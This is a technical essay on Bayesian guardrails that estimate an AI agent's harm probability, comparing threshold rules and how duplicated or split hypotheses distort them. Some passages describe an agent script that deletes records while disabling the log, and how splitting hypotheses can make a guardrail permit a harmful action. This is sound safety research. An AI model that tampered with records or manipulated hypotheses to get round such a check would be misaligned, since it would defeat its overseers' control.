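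After enough safe trials, both estimates fall below a guardrail's fixed limit, and the ratio between them no longer affects whether the guardrail permits the action. But this can take many trials. With a limit of 0.001, the designer who used the tenth root would permit the action after 99 safe trials, and the other designer after 998. With a limit of one in a million, they would need about 100,000 and a million. Someone might run that many trials of a script in a test environment, but to satisfy even the more lenient designer, somebody would have to try a potentially catastrophic action about 100,000 times.

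### Hypotheses that disagree only about harm

A guardrail learns about harm from records such as logs, sensor readings and incident reports. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses that differ only in how they define the harm variable. In one, it equals 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, it equals 1 when the records show harm. As long as recording works, both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so each update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The ratio of their posteriors therefore stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however long the records grow.

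Suppose an agent proposes a script that would probably delete customer records and would also switch off the log that would show the deletions. The "harm occurred" hypothesis gives a harm probability of 0.90, and the "harm was recorded" hypothesis gives 0.01. With equal priors, the average is 0.455. If someone lists the second hypothesis as nine separate entries, each weighted equally with the first hypothesis, the average falls to 0.099. A guardrail with a limit of 0.20 would block the script at the first average and permit it at the second. More evidence from earlier runs with a working log would not change either average, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions when the log works.

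If recording fails, the hypotheses do predict different observations, but the evidence favours the wrong one. Suppose the priors are equal and the script runs anyway, deleting the records but leaving a log that shows no loss. The "occurred" hypothesis gave this log a probability of 0.10, and the "recorded" hypothesis gave it 0.99. Updating on the log lowers the estimated probability of harm from running the same script again from 0.455 to about 0.092. The guardrail would now permit a script that it would have blocked before the deletion. Posterior consistency does not prevent this, because it favours the hypothesis that best describes the process generating the data, and here the data come from the log.

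Statisticians call the underlying problem non-identifiability, which means that some features of a model make no difference to the data. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes models whose relative weights stay at their prior ratio for every possible dataset. A Bayesian can still calculate with such models, but *The Bayesian Way* (2025) points out that the data are uninformative about some of the parameters.

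A different kind of evidence could separate the two hypotheses, such as counting the customer records directly or asking customers whether their accounts still work. A loss that the log missed would show up there, so the hypotheses would predict different observations. But someone has to suspect the log in order to look elsewhere, and an agent that can tamper with one record may be able to tamper with others. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an earlier version of this difficulty. A predictor may have information that someone has tampered with a camera, even though the predicted video looks fine, and the problem is how to train it to report that information.

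LawZero's 2026 design is meant to keep claims and facts apart. It stores most sources as claims, such as a log entry that reads "no records were lost", and treats the loss itself as a separate, unobserved fact, so a false entry need not count as proof that nothing happened. The system still needs a prior for how reliable the log is. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will tend to be favored because one fact can compactly explain many sources. A real loss, for instance, would explain customer complaints and failed invoices as well as a log entry. This is plausible where there are several independent sources, and less so where the log is the only one. They say the assumption needs empirical validation, and accept that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong and that their design only partly solves the problem ARC described.

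### When no listed hypothesis is true

Convergence to the truth also requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and two false hypotheses with equal priors. Under the first, heads has probability p, which is more than 1/2, and under the second, it has probability 1 − p. Each head adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds of the first hypothesis, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk, and the posterior of each hypothesis comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often and never converges.

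In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) calculate how often this produces false confidence when the hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6. The posterior lies between 1% and 99% in only about 27% of datasets after 1,000 tosses, and in fewer than 1% after a million. Nearly every large dataset therefore strongly supports one of two equally wrong hypotheses, and which one it supports is random.

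After a million tosses, copies have little effect. Listing the 0.6 hypothesis a hundred times favors it as much as seeing about 11 more heads than tails, while in a million tosses the two counts typically differ by several hundred or more. But if one hypothesis gives a harm probability of 0.01 and the other 0.50, the average will almost always be close to either 0.01 or 0.50, depending on how the tosses happen to fall.

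If one hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others, the posterior converges to it, though not always quickly. When Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the true value of 0.5, the worse hypothesis still gets a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets with 1,000 tosses. "Closer" also refers only to how well a hypothesis predicts the observed data. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the effect of a wrong model on the quantities that scientists care about can range from none to profound. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) treats a wrong model as somewhat more troublesome than a wrong prior when there are finitely many parameters, because more data reduces the influence of the prior. A longer list of hypotheses can therefore improve the estimate if it includes a possibility the shorter one left out. In the coin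 example, adding "the coin is fair" with any prior above zero makes the posterior converge to the truth.

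## How does a maximum over plausible hypotheses bound the probability of harm?

A guardrail that took the maximum probability of harm over every hypothesis with a positive prior would block almost every action, because for nearly any action, a broad enough list includes some far-fetched hypothesis under which it is certain to cause harm. Researchers have proposed several rules for deciding which hypotheses are plausible enough to count, and these rules can give quite different estimates from the same posterior.

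### Five rules and one list

Suppose the server's guardrail has six hypotheses about the backups, listed here in order of posterior probability. Each row's running total is the sum of its posterior and all those above it.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Running total | Posterior ÷ running total | Harm probability | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
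| B | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.101 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| E | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.063 | 0.45 | 0.027 |
| F | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

A fixed cutoff keeps every hypothesis whose posterior is at least some number, such as 0.10. A relative cutoff of 0.1 keeps every hypothesis at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Here that is A, with a posterior of 0.40, so a hypothesis needs a posterior of at least 0.04.

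The coverage rule comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that learns to maximize a reward but plans for the worst case. The agent takes hypotheses from the top of the list until their total posterior exceeds a fraction β, and ignores the rest. Cohen and Hutter call the agent "95% pessimistic" when β = 0.95.

The α rule keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total in its row. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, used it for an agent that imitates a human, and Bengio and colleagues adopted it for guardrails in their 2024 paper. (The α in their 2026 design is something else, the limit on how much an output may raise the log-odds of harm.)

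The 2024 paper also has a product rule, which selects the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability and uses that hypothesis's harm probability as the estimate. This rule doesn't form a set of plausible hypotheses.

| Rule | Hypotheses used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | all six, weighted | 0.126 |
| Product rule | C | 0.20 |
| Fixed cutoff of 0.10 | A to C | 0.20 |
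| α rule, α = 0.1 | A to D | 0.30 |
| Coverage rule, β = 0.9 | A to E | 0.45 |
| Relative cutoff of 0.1 | A to F | 0.50 |

With a limit of 0.25, the guardrail would run the script under the average, the product rule and the fixed cutoff, and block it under the other three.

Part of this ordering holds for any list. The running total is at most 1, so a hypothesis that passes a fixed cutoff of α also passes the α rule. It is also at least the largest posterior, so a hypothesis that passes the α rule also passes a relative cutoff of α. The coverage rule with β = 1 − α keeps everything that passes the fixed cutoff too, because the hypotheses it leaves out have a combined posterior of less than α. The fixed cutoff is therefore the strictest of these four rules, and any proof that it keeps the true hypothesis also applies to the other three.

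The rules differ most when the posterior is spread thinly. If a thousand hypotheses each have a posterior of 0.001, a fixed cutoff of 0.10 keeps none of them, so there is nothing to take a maximum over. The relative cutoff keeps all thousand, and the coverage rule with β = 0.9 keeps 901. The α rule with α = 0.1 keeps ten, because the tenth hypothesis has a tenth of the running total and the eleventh has less. Which ten it keeps depends on how the designer breaks ties, for example by the order of the list.

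### The product rule and independent data

Bengio and colleagues prove that the product rule eventually gives an upper bound on the true harm probability if the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The proof needs the other conditions for posterior consistency too, which guarantee that the true hypothesis eventually has the largest posterior and keeps it. Call that posterior q\* and the true harm probability p\*, and let q and p be the corresponding figures for the hypothesis that the rule selects. Then q\* is at least q, and qp is at least q\*p\*, since the rule selects the largest product. So

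q\*p ≥ qp ≥ q\*p\*,

and dividing by q\* gives p ≥ p\*. This holds for every action at once, because the ranking of the posteriors doesn't depend on the action.

The product rule can underestimate the probability of harm until the true hypothesis ranks highest. If F is the true hypothesis in the table, the script has a 50% chance of causing harm, but the rule's estimate is 20%. Under the same conditions, the posterior average also approaches the true harm probability, but it may approach from below.

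One condition for posterior consistency is that the hypotheses make different predictions, which excludes exact copies and pairs such as "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded". The product rule's guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases in which more evidence can't distinguish the hypotheses.

### Why the true hypothesis rarely drops out

The guarantee for the α rule does not require independent data or distinct hypotheses. The proof shows that the posterior of the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to fall very far, and it does not need that posterior to become the largest.

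The proof works with the inverse of that posterior. Suppose the backups really are corrupt and that this hypothesis has a posterior of 1/2, so the inverse is 2. If the restore test succeeds, the posterior of corruption falls to 0.25, as before, and the inverse rises to 4. If it fails, the posterior rises to 0.875 and the inverse falls to 8/7. Since corrupt backups pass the test 30% of the time, the expected value of the inverse after the test is

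0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8/7 = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2,

exactly where it started. A misleading result can lower the posterior of the true hypothesis, but such results are correspondingly rare.

The same cancellation happens with any list. Let qⱼ be the posterior of hypothesis j and Lⱼ(z) the probability that it assigns to the next observation z, given everything seen so far. Stars again mark the true hypothesis. After observing z, the inverse posterior is

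Σⱼ qⱼLⱼ(z) / (q\*L\*(z)).

To take the expectation, we multiply by L\*(z) and sum over z. L\*(z) cancels and each hypothesis's probabilities add up to 1, so the result is 1/q\*, the inverse posterior before the observation. If some observations have zero probability under the true hypothesis but not under others, the sum omits those terms and the expectation is lower. The inverse posterior therefore never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

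Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to work by Jean Ville in 1939, bounds the probability that a supermartingale ever reaches a level λ. If the supermartingale can't be negative and starts at W, that probability is at most W/λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price never rises in expectation. Someone who buys at 1 and waits for the price to reach 20 can succeed at most one time in twenty, since otherwise the purchase would make money on average.

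If the true hypothesis has a prior of π, its inverse posterior starts at 1/π. The probability that it ever reaches 1/(δπ) is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior stays above δπ at every step. In that case, if α is smaller than δπ, the true hypothesis always passes a fixed cutoff of α, and therefore passes the α rule too. Whenever the true hypothesis is in the set, the maximum harm probability over the set is at least the true harm probability.

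For example, if the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01 and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, any α below 0.0005 is enough. That 5% covers the guardrail's whole lifetime. If the designer instead allowed a 5% chance of failure at each check and added up the chances, the bound would reach 100% after twenty checks and guarantee nothing. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* describes the inequality itself as "quite tight" in practice, so there is little room to improve on it.

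The same floor also gives a much weaker bound based on the product rule. The true harm probability is at most the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δπ. In the six-hypothesis table, the largest product is 0.030, and dividing it by 0.0005 gives a bound of 60, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues recommend the α rule over the product rule when the data aren't independent.

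Because the α rule doesn't need distinct hypotheses, it can help with harm that goes unrecorded. If α is small enough and the log has never failed, the set is very likely to keep both the "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" hypotheses. The estimate for the script that switches off the log would then be at least 0.90, compared with an average of 0.455. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if tampering with the record is harm under the true hypothesis, an AI system could use this to avoid tampering even the first time.

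### Choosing the threshold

The condition that α must be smaller than δπ is hard to check, because π is the prior of the true hypothesis and nobody knows which hypothesis that is. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below it. They admit that this requires an estimate and say they can't offer general guidance on making one.

In the theorem for the α rule, Bengio and colleagues assign priors to the positions in a numbered list of hypotheses, and they note in a footnote that the hypotheses no longer have to be distinct. π is therefore the prior of one entry, not the total prior of all entries that make the same predictions. The guarantee holds for any list the designer supplies, but the α it requires depends on how the list divides the prior weight among its entries.

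Gathering evidence before giving the system any control can make π larger. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting a human act for a while and then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half of the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true one. But if each false hypothesis departs from the truth at a different step, each observation eliminates only one and the weight grows slowly.

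Other rules don't require knowing or estimating π. The proof in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the ratio of a hypothesis's prior to its posterior, which starts at 1 for every hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ratio ever reaches 1/δ for the true hypothesis is at most δ. A guardrail could therefore keep each hypothesis until its posterior falls to a fraction δ of its own prior, which is a twentieth if δ is 0.05. This own-prior rule gives the same guarantee as the α rule.

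*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) reviews a rule that needs no prior over hypotheses. Before each observation, a forecaster makes a best guess from earlier data only. The rule drops a hypothesis once the probability these guesses assigned to the whole record is more than 1/δ times the probability the hypothesis assigned to it. The set of remaining hypotheses is small only if the forecaster predicts well.

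Both rules start with every hypothesis in the set and remove one only when the evidence counts against it. Until then, they would keep a hypothesis that the script wipes every machine in the company, even if its prior is one in a billion. A guardrail using either rule could therefore block everything for a long time. The α rule excludes such far-fetched hypotheses from the start, but its guarantee fails if one of them is true.

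### Events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter use the coverage rule to prevent harm that nobody has defined in advance. Their agent can hand control to a mentor, such as a human operator. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cause any event of a certain kind, roughly those that a program can detect within set limits on time and memory. If the mentor never causes such an event, it probably never happens.

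The proof relies on keeping a pessimistic variant of the true hypothesis in the set. The variant makes the same predictions as the truth until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can separate the two, so the variant's posterior stays at a fixed fraction c of the true hypothesis's posterior, and Ville's inequality limits how far both can fall. Evidence that can't distinguish two hypotheses was a problem for the average, but here it makes the agent cautious. While the variant is in the set, the worst-case value of causing the event is zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

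The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(cπ). Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of π = 0.01 and the variant has a thousandth of that, so c = 0.001. To guarantee a probability of failure of at most 1%, β has to be at least 0.9999999. An agent that is "95% pessimistic" (β = 0.95) has no guarantee, because the bound is 5,000 and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A period of mentor control could raise π, but it wouldn't change c.

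The caution applies to every new event, good or bad. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, accept the same caution but replace the maximum with an ordinary Bayesian average. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large loss, −L. If an action has a probability p of leading to that loss from then on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The agent defers to a mentor when the value of its best plan is −1 or lower. With L at a million, a probability of about one in 500,000 is enough to make it defer.

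An average can therefore be as cautious as a maximum if the possible loss is large enough. Ebtekar and Cohen also describe the 2020 safety bound as looser than theirs because it depends on the complexity of the true environment. This dependence enters the 2020 formula through π.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the 2024 rules in the simulated bandit experiment with ten options and 1,024 equally probable values for a hidden string of bits. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Here, each reward is random, with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean that depends on the option's features and the hidden string. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set that level at roughly the mean reward expected of the best of the ten options. Choosing an option whose mean equals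 that level causes an explosion half the time, so the options with the highest mean rewards are also the most dangerous.

An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent tends to choose options that it expects to yield high rewards, and a guardrail removes any option whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit. If the guardrail rejects all ten options, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Three estimated the chance of an explosion, using the posterior average, the product rule and the α rule respectively, and the fourth used the true probability as a benchmark.

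The benchmark guardrail almost eliminated explosions when the limit was low. At a limit of 0.1, explosions were common even though the guardrail's estimates were perfect, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The theorems bound the risk of each action, so a designer who wants to limit the risk over a whole episode has to set a much lower limit.

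The posterior average also prevented all explosions at low limits. At higher limits, the agent often caused explosions and generally earned less than it did with the benchmark. With α close to 0, the α rule's set was large and the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, even when the limit was fairly high. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the α rule performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product rule was about as conservative as the α rule with a low α, although the experiment violated the product rule's assumptions that the data are independent and the hypotheses distinct.

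Bengio and colleagues ran another 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose at random and nothing stopped it, to check how often the α rule's estimate was at least the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem guarantees very little at those values. Each string has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above 0.001.

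For actions with a true risk of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The high overall success rate came from the less dangerous actions. This is a serious failure because a guardrail's main job is to identify dangerous actions. One likely reason for the underestimates is that a large α keeps very few hypotheses when the posterior is spread out. Before the first reward, all 1,024 strings are tied, so an α of 0.1 keeps only ten of them.

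A tiny α doesn't always stop an agent from acting. Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator on a made-up travel agency, where it had to learn how an employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. It considered about half a million models of the employee and used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, it asked the employee for help about 487 times on average, or roughly 4% of the occasions when a client needed a restaurant, and no client left. Each request gave it information about the employee, so the remaining models' predictions soon agreed. In the bandit experiment, the agent gets no reward to learn from when the guardrail rejects an option, and if the guardrail rejects all ten, the agent gets no further chance. How much a cautious threshold restricts the agent therefore depends partly on whether the agent has a safe way to learn more.

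These simulations are small enough to calculate the posterior exactly, which a real-world guardrail can't do. Introducing Bengio's post about the paper on the Alignment Forum, one of its co-authors described the work as maths plus some toy experiments, and agreed that obtaining such a posterior is probably the hard part. According to Bengio and colleagues, approximating the α rule's set of hypotheses is much harder than approximating the posterior alone, and to take the maximum, the guardrail also has to search for the plausible hypothesis that gives harm the highest probability each time the agent proposes an action.

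The experiment can't show whether the maximum depends on how the hypotheses are listed. Some of the 1,024 strings can be duplicates, but Bengio and colleagues never added or removed duplicates to see whether the guardrails' decisions would change.

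## Does the maximum change when hypotheses are copied or divided into identical pieces?

The maximum can change in both cases. Dividing a hypothesis into identical pieces never changes the average, but it can remove the only hypothesis that assigns a high probability to harm from the set over which a guardrail takes the maximum. Copying a hypothesis at full weight distorts the average and three of the five rules for choosing plausible hypotheses. Each of the five rules is vulnerable to copying, division, or both.

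### One list in four versions

Suppose a guardrail has three hypotheses about a script: a benign one (B), a dangerous one (D) and an extreme one (E).

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.896 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.9 |

Someone could list B ten times, each time with its full weight. They could also divide either B or D into ten equal pieces that share its weight. The copies and pieces make exactly the same predictions as the originals, so these changes add no information about the script. The estimated harm probabilities are as follows.

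| Rule | Original list | Ten full-weight copies of B | B divided in ten | D divided in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.0545 | 0.0069 | 0.0545 | 0.0545 |
| Fixed cutoff of 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Relative cutoff of 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| α rule, α = 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Coverage rule, β = 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

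In the original list, B and D pass every threshold and E passes none. D's posterior is above 0.05 and equals about 11% of B's posterior and about 10% of the running total. B covers only 0.896 of the posterior, so the coverage rule also includes D, which brings the total to 0.996, and stops before E. The maximum harm probability is therefore 0.5, from D. The product rule also selects D, because its posterior times its harm probability is 0.05, compared with 0.0036 for E and 0.0009 for B.

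When B appears ten times, the weights add up to 9.064, so normalization divides every entry by 9.064. Each copy of B then has a posterior of 0.099, and D has 0.011. D now fails the fixed cutoff and the α rule. The copies of B cover 0.989 of the posterior, so the coverage rule stops before it gets to D. The relative cutoff and the product rule only compare entries with each other, and D still has 11% of the weight of a single B, so both estimates stay at 0.5.

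When B is divided into ten identical pieces, each has a posterior of 0.0896, so D, with 0.100, becomes the most probable entry on the list. The relative cutoff is 2% of the highest posterior, so it falls from 0.018 to 0.002. E's posterior of 0.004 now exceeds the cutoff, and the estimate rises to 0.9. The other rules still include D and exclude E.

When D is split into ten pieces, each has a posterior of 0.010. That is below both the fixed cutoff and 2% of B's posterior, and even the first piece is only 1.1% of the running total. These three rules therefore leave only B, and the estimate is 0.001. The coverage rule still gives 0.5 because it needs six pieces of D to get from 0.896 past 0.95. Under the product rule, each piece of D scores 0.005, still more than E's 0.0036.

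With a limit of 0.05 and the original list, the guardrail would block the script under all six rules. After D is divided, the guardrail would permit the script under three of them, although D is as probable as before.

### Full-weight copies

Adding a full-weight copy of a hypothesis does not change the prior times the likelihood of any other entry, and normalization divides all entries by the same number. Such copies therefore do not affect rules that depend only on ratios between single entries, whichever hypothesis is copied. This is an advantage of the relative cutoff and the product rule over the average, which fell by a factor of eight in the example.

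The other three rules (the fixed cutoff, the α rule and the coverage rule) compare an entry with a total, and copies inflate the total. Listing B three times is enough to remove D under all three. The average then falls to 0.020, while the maximum falls to 0.001 in a single step, because D's harm probability no longer counts once D is out of the set.

Each extra copy of the harmful hypothesis E raises the average. But copying E never gets it past the fixed cutoff or the α rule, because each copy is tested separately and none weighs more than the original did. Only the coverage rule eventually includes E, at 14 entries, when B and D together no longer cover 95% of the posterior.

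The α rule also tests strings separately in the exploding-bandit experiment, where some theories correctly get extra prior weight because two strings represent them. The rule compares each string with the strings ranked above it, so the second string doesn't make the theory any more likely to be included.

If a program loads the same file of hypotheses three times by mistake, the average doesn't change, and neither do the estimates from the relative cutoff, the coverage rule and the product rule. The α rule's estimate can change. A hypothesis passes this rule only if its weight is at least α/(1 − α) times the total weight ranked above it. Copying every hypothesis k times multiplies that total by k, so the test becomes k times stricter. With α at 0.05, a hypothesis normally needs about 5.3% of the weight above it, and D has 11.2%. Loading the file three times raises the requirement to 15.8%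 of the original total, so D drops out and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.001. The fixed cutoff also excludes D, because D's posterior is split into three entries of 0.033 each.

### Identical pieces

To the α rule, dividing D in ten looks just like listing B ten times. In both cases the first entry for D has

0.1 / (10 × 0.896 + 0.1) ≈ 0.011

of the running total. But the two changes mean different things. Ten full-weight copies of B really do lower the total probability of D, from 10% to about 1%, so a lower estimate at least agrees with the new weights, however poorly justified those weights are. Dividing D doesn't lower its probability, and the maximum ignores it anyway.

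Dividing D into three pieces is enough to remove it under the fixed cutoff and the α rule, and six pieces are enough under the relative cutoff. Removing a more probable hypothesis takes more pieces, but with enough of them, any hypothesis that has a rival outside the group can fall below a relative cutoff or fail an α test.

If the weights are carried over correctly and the guardrail uses a threshold and a maximum, a person who wants an action approved has reason to describe the harmful possibilities in detail, rather than the harmless ones, as they would to manipulate an average over equally weighted entries. An engineer could do this innocently by recording irrelevant circumstances alongside each way that a script might destroy data.

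The coverage rule gives some protection. The hypotheses it leaves out have a combined posterior of less than 1 − β, so it can't leave out every piece of a group whose total posterior is at least 1 − β. If β is 0.95, it always includes some piece of D, which has a posterior of 10%, even if D is divided into a million pieces. The same argument applies to groups of different hypotheses. If those with a harm probability of at least 0.5 have a combined posterior of 5% or more, the estimate is at least 0.5.

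Below that level, the protection no longer holds. For example, three other hypotheses might have posteriors of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02, with only the second predicting serious harm. The coverage rule includes the first two, which together reach 0.98. If someone divides the second into three pieces of about 0.013 each, the third hypothesis ranks above all of them. The first and third together reach 0.96, so the rule stops before including any of the pieces.

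The product rule's estimate stayed the same for all four versions of the list, but only because ten pieces were too few to change it. With 14 pieces, each piece of D scores about 0.00357, just below E's 0.0036, so the rule selects E and the estimate rises to 0.9, an error on the side of caution. If E weren't on the list, dividing D into 56 pieces would make the rule select B, and the estimate would fall to 0.001.

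The coverage rule's estimate can also jump upwards. Once D is split into 26 or more pieces, E outranks each of them and enters the set first. With D in 30 pieces, the coverage and product rules give 0.9, the fixed cutoff, the relative cutoff and the α rule give 0.001, and the average is still 0.0545.

If D is true, further evidence usually returns it to the set after splitting has excluded it. With D in ten pieces, the α rule includes it again once the new observations are about 4.7 times as probable under D as under B. The fixed cutoff of 0.05 is an exception. If D is in more than 20 equal pieces, none of them can ever reach the cutoff, and the set ends up empty as D approaches certainty.

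Evidence can't undo the effect of splitting when the hypotheses agree about every observation, as with the script that switches off the log. With equal priors and α at 0.05, the rule includes both "harm occurred" (0.90) and "harm was recorded" (0.01), so the estimate is 0.90. Dividing "harm occurred" into 20 equal pieces leaves the first piece with 1/21 of the running total, or 4.8%. This is below α, so the rule excludes all 20 pieces and the estimate falls to 0.01. As long as the log works, no observation changes the first piece's share, so the estimate stays at 0.01. The average is 0.455 before and after the split.

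Imitation has the same weakness. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses the α rule's set to train an agent to stay close to a trusted person's behaviour. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. This is meant to improve on an average, which still gives a little weight to far-fetched possibilities that an optimizer can exploit. This argument is good if the correct model is in the set, but splitting that model can remove it. Suppose the models of the person have the same posteriors as B, D and E, D is correct, and some action has a probability of zero under D and 0.8 under B. With the original list, the imitator would never take that action. With D split into ten pieces, it would take it 80% of the time.

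### What happens to the guarantee

This is consistent with the theorems. If D is true and has a prior π of 0.20, setting α = 0.05 guarantees only that the chance of ever dropping D is at most α/π, or 25%. After D is divided into ten pieces, each piece has a prior of 0.02 and the bound rises to 250%, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Because the pieces are identical, any of them can be treated as the true hypothesis, and the one with the largest prior gives the best bound. The guarantee still holds after a split only if the designer lowers α in proportion to the prior of that largest piece. α therefore has to fall less when the split is uneven. For example, if D has a prior of 0.2 and is split into one piece with 0.18 and a thousand others that share the remaining 0.02, α only has to fall by a tenth. This should help when hypotheses are programs and shorter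 programs get larger priors, since the shortest version of a hypothesis will usually have a substantial share of its total prior.

Lowering α also admits other hypotheses, which can raise the estimate. For a 5% chance of failure, α has to be 0.01 with the original list and 0.001 with D in ten equal pieces. At 0.01, the set contains B and D, and the estimate is 0.5. At 0.001, the set also contains E, and the estimate is 0.9. The guarantee holds in both cases, but the estimate still depends on how the list divides D.

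Dividing the correct model into ten and lowering α to match may make the imitator ask for help more often, and it weakens the proven limit on those requests. The bound that Cohen and colleagues prove is proportional to 1/α³ and also grows roughly in proportion to 1/π, so it rises nearly ten-thousandfold. They call the dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better bound exists, so the actual number of requests may grow much less.

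The coverage rule needs no such adjustment. Identical pieces update together, so the floor of δπ applies to their combined posterior, with π as their combined prior, however many pieces there are. If D is true and δ is 0.05, this floor is 0.01, and setting β = 0.99 keeps at least one piece of D in the set with probability at least 95%. Full-weight copies of other hypotheses can still break the guarantee, because they lower D's combined prior.

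Dividing a hypothesis also doesn't affect the own-prior rule, because each piece's posterior and prior shrink by the same factor. In the example, the posterior is 1.28 times the prior for B, 0.5 times for D and 0.04 times for E. With δ at 0.05, the rule includes B and D in all four versions of the list. Copies of B lower D's ratio, but never below 0.39, which is D's likelihood divided by B's. Copies of hypotheses that fit badly raise every ratio, because they lower the average likelihood that each hypothesis is compared with. Listing E four times raises its own ratio to 0.051, so the rule includes E and the estimate becomes 0.9.

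### A cutoff on likelihood alone

Copying or dividing a hypothesis changes the weights, but each copy or piece gives the evidence the same probability as the original did. A designer could therefore select hypotheses by relative likelihood instead of weight. Relative likelihood is a hypothesis's likelihood divided by the highest likelihood on the list, and it is 1 for B, 0.39 for D and 0.03 for E. A cutoff of 0.05 includes B and D in all four versions of the list, so the estimate is always 0.5, and it would stay the same with any number of exact copies or identical pieces.

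Statisticians have used this measure for decades, and machine-learning researchers have recently taken it up. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) use it to build credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that a predictor reports instead of a single one. They present this as a way to avoid specifying a prior, which is hard to do meaningfully for neural networks. They illustrate the choice of cutoff with ten tosses of a fair coin, six of which land heads. The best-fitting hypothesis is that heads has a probability of 0.6. The true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of about 0.82, so a cutoff of 0.9 excludes it. A cutoff of 0.8 includes it, along with more false hypotheses.

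The number of hypotheses matters again when guaranteeing a limit on the chance of dropping the true one. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that drops a hypothesis when its relative likelihood falls below z. (The agent then assumes the best of the remaining hypotheses, to encourage exploration. A later version inspired Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent.) For any single rival, the chance that the evidence ever favours it over the truth by a factor of 1/z is at most z, so the chance that this happens for at least one rival is at most z times the number of rivals. With a thousand rivals, a bound of 5% requires z = 0.00005.

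Exact duplicates don't count towards this total, because two identical rivals overtake the true hypothesis at the same moment. But the designer has to recognize duplicates to leave them out. The requirement is also about as strict as the α rule's with equal priors, where α has to be below δ divided by the number of hypotheses. The two are similar because equal priors make ratios of posteriors the same as ratios of likelihoods, so a likelihood cutoff is a relative cutoff that treats every distinct hypothesis as equally credible in advance.

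That is a large concession, because some hypotheses are contrived to fit the data, like the pessimistic variants of the truth in the safety proof by Cohen and Hutter. One such variant might agree with the truth except that it predicts the next new script will wipe every machine in the company. These variants fit the past data as well as the truth does, so any likelihood cutoff that includes the true hypothesis also includes them. If the list has one for every untried action, the estimated harm probability of every untried action is close to 1.

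Only the prior can exclude these variants. If the true hypothesis has the highest posterior and a variant has a thousandth of the true hypothesis's prior, a relative cutoff of 0.02 drops the variant but a likelihood cutoff doesn't. Cohen and colleagues mention a prior that halves with each additional bit of program length. Under that prior, a variant six bits longer than the true hypothesis would fail the same relative cutoff. They add that program lengths depend on the programming language and that there are no clear criteria for choosing one. So a designer who uses this prior to exclude contrived hypotheses is again relying on weights that depend on how the hypotheses are described.

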